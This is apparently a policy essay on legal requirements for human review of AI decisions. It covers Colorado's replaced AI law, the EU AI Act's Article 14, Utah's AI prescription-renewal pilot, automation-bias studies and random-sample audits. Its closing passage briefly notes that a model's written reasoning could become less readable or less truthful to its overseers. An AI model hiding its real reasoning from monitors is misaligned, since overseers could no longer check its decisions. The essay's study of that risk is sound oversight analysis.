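Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first comprehensive state law on "high-risk" AI, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It required organisations to guard against algorithmic discrimination and let people appeal important decisions, with human review if technically feasible. The Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked enforcement in April (Scace (2026), *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state replaced it in May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

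Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, defines human review well. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output". But people have a right to this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". As automated decisions get cheaper, paying a person to reconsider one will look less reasonable.

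Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The attorney general must also report on enforcement each January from 2028, but that duty expires on 1 January 2030, so legislators will receive only two reports. The reports will include the number of lawsuits and warnings, but not how often a human reviewer changed a decision.

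Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. That person must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

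The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, mainly because technical standards were late. It could postpone them again. A fixed date also would not close a gap in Article 14, under which a system can comply if its overseer is able to reject its outputs but never does.

Companies were already using AI for such decisions when Colorado replaced its law and the EU delayed its own. Neither set of rules had yet applied to any decision, so the changes cannot have been a response to how the rules worked in practice. The cost of complying was enough to produce opposition before the rules took effect.

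### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 that can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI. In October 2025 the office signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which allowed Doctronic for 12 months to use AI to renew prescriptions. The system covers 191 common drugs and cannot start or change a treatment, or renew prescriptions for controlled drugs. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

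Utah planned from the start to reduce doctors' role in checking the AI's prescription renewals. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, describes three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, doctors check renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in the third they check only a random sample. Accounts of the numbers differ. Healthesystems gives 250 patients for the first phase and 1,000 for the second, while Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by checks on about 10%.

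Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined. Reviewers therefore disagreed with the AI or wanted more information in about 15% of all cases (0.72 × 0.09 + 0.28 × 0.31), so the review was not a formality.

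However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and worked from information the AI had gathered. The published results also include a higher figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it, so a second opinion could only raise the figure. The state has begun an independent review.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot immediately. Officials refused the next day, pointing out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, which will no longer be true in the later phases. Utah has since listed several changes to the pilot, including outside validation of the company's data and the removal of one drug.

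Utah has meanwhile approved other companies. Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must also have a doctor review its first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. By October 2026 the experiment also included Nolla and August AI (Bruce 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The health law scholar Michelle Mello warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to "a much larger presence of AI in healthcare than we originally envisioned".

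The doctors' review could also end without a public decision, because the office's director can amend the company's safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division. The director can use the same power to tighten the protocol, and the office can cancel the agreement at any time.

### Does human review work?

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, such as recognise a bad recommendation. He also argued that a nominal human check can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its mistakes to the person checking it. Green proposed requiring an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the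 algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case.

Later experiments mostly support him. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. People with no AI or an unbiased one chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured candidates of one race, people also favoured those candidates up to 90% of the time.

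Training did not stop doctors from being misled by mistakes in AI advice. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put mistakes into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the others.

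Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that each had an intuitive but wrong answer, and secretly controlled whether an optional AI assistant was right. In their first experiment, compared with people who had no AI, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the effect.

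The tasks were artificial, and the doctors saw far more errors than a good system would make. But rare errors may be even harder to catch, because a reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct outputs has little reason to expect a wrong one.

A study of real decisions by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) was more encouraging. It examined a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused a program to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. It probably helped that they also had the caller's account and the family's records, whereas reviewers in the experiments had fewer ways to discover that the AI was mistaken. Human review can evidently work, but a law that requires only a human's presence does not ensure that the reviewer has the means to find mistakes.

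### Rights that people cannot sign away

A legislature can stop people from waiving a safeguard before a dispute arises, so that an employer or bank cannot remove it through a standard form. People can still waive it once a dispute has arisen and they know what is at stake. American car dealers have had this protection from arbitration clauses since 2002. SB 947 comes fairly close to this approach, because an individual employee cannot waive the law, and a union can do so only in an agreement that waives it explicitly and provides other protection from algorithmic management.

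People may abuse a right they cannot waive. English debtors used the case stated to delay payment. A right to human review of AI decisions would need protection against similar delays, such as letting an undisputed part of the decision take effect at once.

### Permission that expires or depends on results

When permission to use an AI system has an expiry date, its supporters have to win a renewal. Expiry dates on the FAA's business-jet exemptions, for example, let the agency refuse to extend them when it found that holders had broken the conditions. Utah's agreements are also temporary, and according to Counsel Stack's *Utah Statutes* (2024), the law that authorises them has its own expiry date.

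Renewing a law that has an expiry date can become routine, especially once people depend on the service it allows. Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date can also be wrongly put on the safeguard instead of the permission, as in Colorado, where the attorney general's duty to report will expire but companies can go on using automated systems.

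Regulators can also publish the performance a system must reach before they relax a condition. Automatic landing is the best precedent, partly because the relaxation was reversible. Regulators could similarly require review again if an AI system's error rate rises.

This works only if someone can recognise an error, which is hard when a loan or job application is refused. Companies may also adjust a system to score well on the chosen measure. Developers replace AI models far more often than manufacturers redesign airliners, so a good record may belong to a version that is no longer in use. Colorado will require developers to report material updates to the organisations that use their systems, but a regulator would also have to decide which updates require new tests.

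### Re-deciding a random sample

Complaints reveal only the errors that people notice and have the energy to contest. A regulator can find others by having independent people decide a random sample of cases again. The FTC did something similar when it helped a sample of people check their credit reports.

Suppose an AI makes a very large number of decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. The chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains no errors is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one error, 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so reviewers need to sample at least 299 decisions. The required sample size is roughly 3 divided by the error rate.

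| True error rate | Decisions to re-decide for a 95% chance of including an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Reviewers also miss errors. If they recognise only half of them, they must check 598 decisions instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding one when the error rate is 1%. Measuring the error rate takes a larger sample. If the true rate is about 3%, estimating it to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 decisions.

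For common errors, the number of decisions sampled matters much more than the percentage. If an AI issues 2,000 renewals a month and two are dangerous, doctors who check 10% of them have only a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the two. Even if Utah's doctors had found no errors in the first 250 cases, they could have ruled out only an error rate above about 1.2%. Sampling works well for monitoring ordinary mistakes but is poor at detecting rare disasters, so regulators also need incident reports and deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

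The people who re-decide the cases should do so before seeing the AI's answer. In a 2024 experiment by Ujué Agudo and colleagues, people judging mock criminal cases were more accurate if they recorded their own view before receiving incorrect advice from an AI. Independent reviewers also disagree with one another, so each disagreement with the AI needs to be examined before it counts as an error.

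### Publishing how often reviewers reverse the machine

A published reversal rate lets outsiders see whether reviews change decisions. For example, the high success rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage drew attention to decisions that insurers might otherwise have defended one at a time. Neither SB 947 nor Colorado's new law requires a published reversal rate. Doctronic must report to the state each month how often doctors agree with its AI.

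A low reversal rate is ambiguous, because the AI may be accurate or the reviewers may be inattentive. Airports test screeners' attention by sometimes adding the image of a fictitious weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and recording whether the screener notices it. An organisation could test its reviewers in the same way by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to their queue, as long as it removed them before anyone acted on them. Publishing the share that reviewers caught would make the reversal rate much more informative. It would also reduce reviewers' temptation to reverse good decisions just to look independent.

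### Reviewers with money, information and practice

Reviewers need time, which costs money. They also need information that does not come from the system they are checking. The defendants in the Horizon cases lacked such information, and the Californian regulator that supervised Cruise also lacked it at first.

In Utah, Doctronic's system relies largely on the patient's answers, a photograph of the prescription label and a database of prescriptions. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' health records as well. These records could show both the AI and the doctor checking it a diagnosis that the patient forgot to mention. The state's later list of changes includes stronger requirements on health records.

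A legislature can easily cut a reviewer's budget while leaving the reviewer's legal powers intact. A fee on each automated decision would give the reviewer income that grows with the number of decisions and does not depend on an annual vote. However, a reviewer that depends on those fees might become reluctant to stop the system that generates them.

Reviewers also need to keep practising the task themselves. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous bowel growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall, but the result is consistent with the decline in airline pilots' manual skills.

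Hospitals could schedule regular sessions in which doctors work without AI, much as airlines use simulators. But if the AI is better than the doctor, some patients would get worse care so that the doctor could practise. Practising on old cases with known outcomes would avoid this problem, but it is less realistic. In both cases, the hospital would pay up front to maintain a skill it may seldom need.

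### Constitutions and treaties

An ordinary majority cannot easily remove a safeguard that is part of a constitution or a treaty. A person facing deportation who claims American citizenship still has a right to have a court decide that claim, a century after the Supreme Court recognised that right.

Constitutional rights have already protected people from algorithms. In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose public funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret formula. A federal court ruled for her because the contractor had not explained which factors the formula used or the reasons for her result. The Constitution's guarantee of due process applied without a legislature having to foresee the formula.

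But the effect of entrenched words depends on the people who interpret them. The Vienna Convention still requires a driver, but governments have agreed that an approved machine can satisfy the requirement. Entrenchment also protects a safeguard less from courts than from legislators. The Supreme Court relied on the Constitution to remove the legislative veto and the independence of the Federal Trade Commission.

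### The case against locking in a human

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that none of several justifications, including accuracy, the chance to take part and the need for reasons, supports a general right to a human decision. Human officials can also be inaccurate, biased and unable to explain themselves. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". If a well-calibrated system gives a group of people a 20% risk of default, about 20% of them default. This right would also include protection against discrimination and invasions of privacy.

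In *From Negative to Positive Algorithm Rights* (2022), Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, and Kat Hefter point out that people at first distrusted DNA analysis, but defendants later demanded it to prove their innocence. If algorithms become more accurate and fairer than officials, people may similarly demand that an algorithm decide their case. On this view, people should have a right to the better decision, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

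Aviation supports part of this argument. If a treaty had required a flight engineer in every large airliner, airlines might still be paying for a third crew member, even though the 1981 task force concluded that one was not justified on safety grounds. A permanent right to human review could likewise require hospitals to keep reviewers who introduce more mistakes than they correct.

However, a right to the better decision helps people only if someone independent measures which decision is better. Otherwise, the company selling the system will usually have the most data and the most confident answer. Accuracy also doesn't answer every objection. In the 1970s, for example, French senators feared that officials would avoid responsibility.

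One compromise would be to entrench independent measurement, published results and a way to correct mistakes, while letting regulators choose how to check each system. For example, they could replace a human reviewer with a second AI system from a different developer if tests showed that the second system caught more errors. But a flexible rule is easier to weaken. Britain's new law on automated decisions already lets a minister specify what counts as meaningful human involvement.

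### Administrative law as a model

Caputo draws five lessons from administrative law for people who might let AI systems help to govern AI:

- Overseers can balance giving an expert delegate enough power against the risk that it pursues the wrong goals.
- They should delegate for specific, limited purposes and keep some decisions for humans.
- Procedures, such as a duty to give the true reasons for a decision, can partly make up for an overseer's lack of expertise.
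- Public participation improves decisions and makes them more legitimate.
- Relying on somebody more competent is sometimes sensible.

Caputo gives the example of a company that lets an AI propose the level of risk at which the company must test a new model thoroughly. The AI would follow clear guidance and an established procedure, and an accountable human might still accept or reject its proposal.

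These are reasonable lessons for setting up a delegation, but Caputo does not discuss how the safeguards change afterwards. The "intelligible principle" requirement, one of his models for limiting AI, has rarely restrained Congress, and agencies often skip the public comment he recommends. He cites the end of Chevron deference as an example of courts limiting agencies' autonomy, but the courts took forty years to make that correction. An AI system could make a huge number of decisions before a court reconsidered a similar mistake.

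Caputo suggests that people may eventually understand an AI's reasons better than an official's, for instance by reading the text in which a model works through a problem. Tomek Korbak and colleagues, whose 2025 paper he cites, call this opportunity "fragile" because changes in how developers train models could make that text less readable or less truthful. A rule that relied on the text would need to require regular tests of whether it still reflected how the model reached its decisions, and to restore other checks if it did not.
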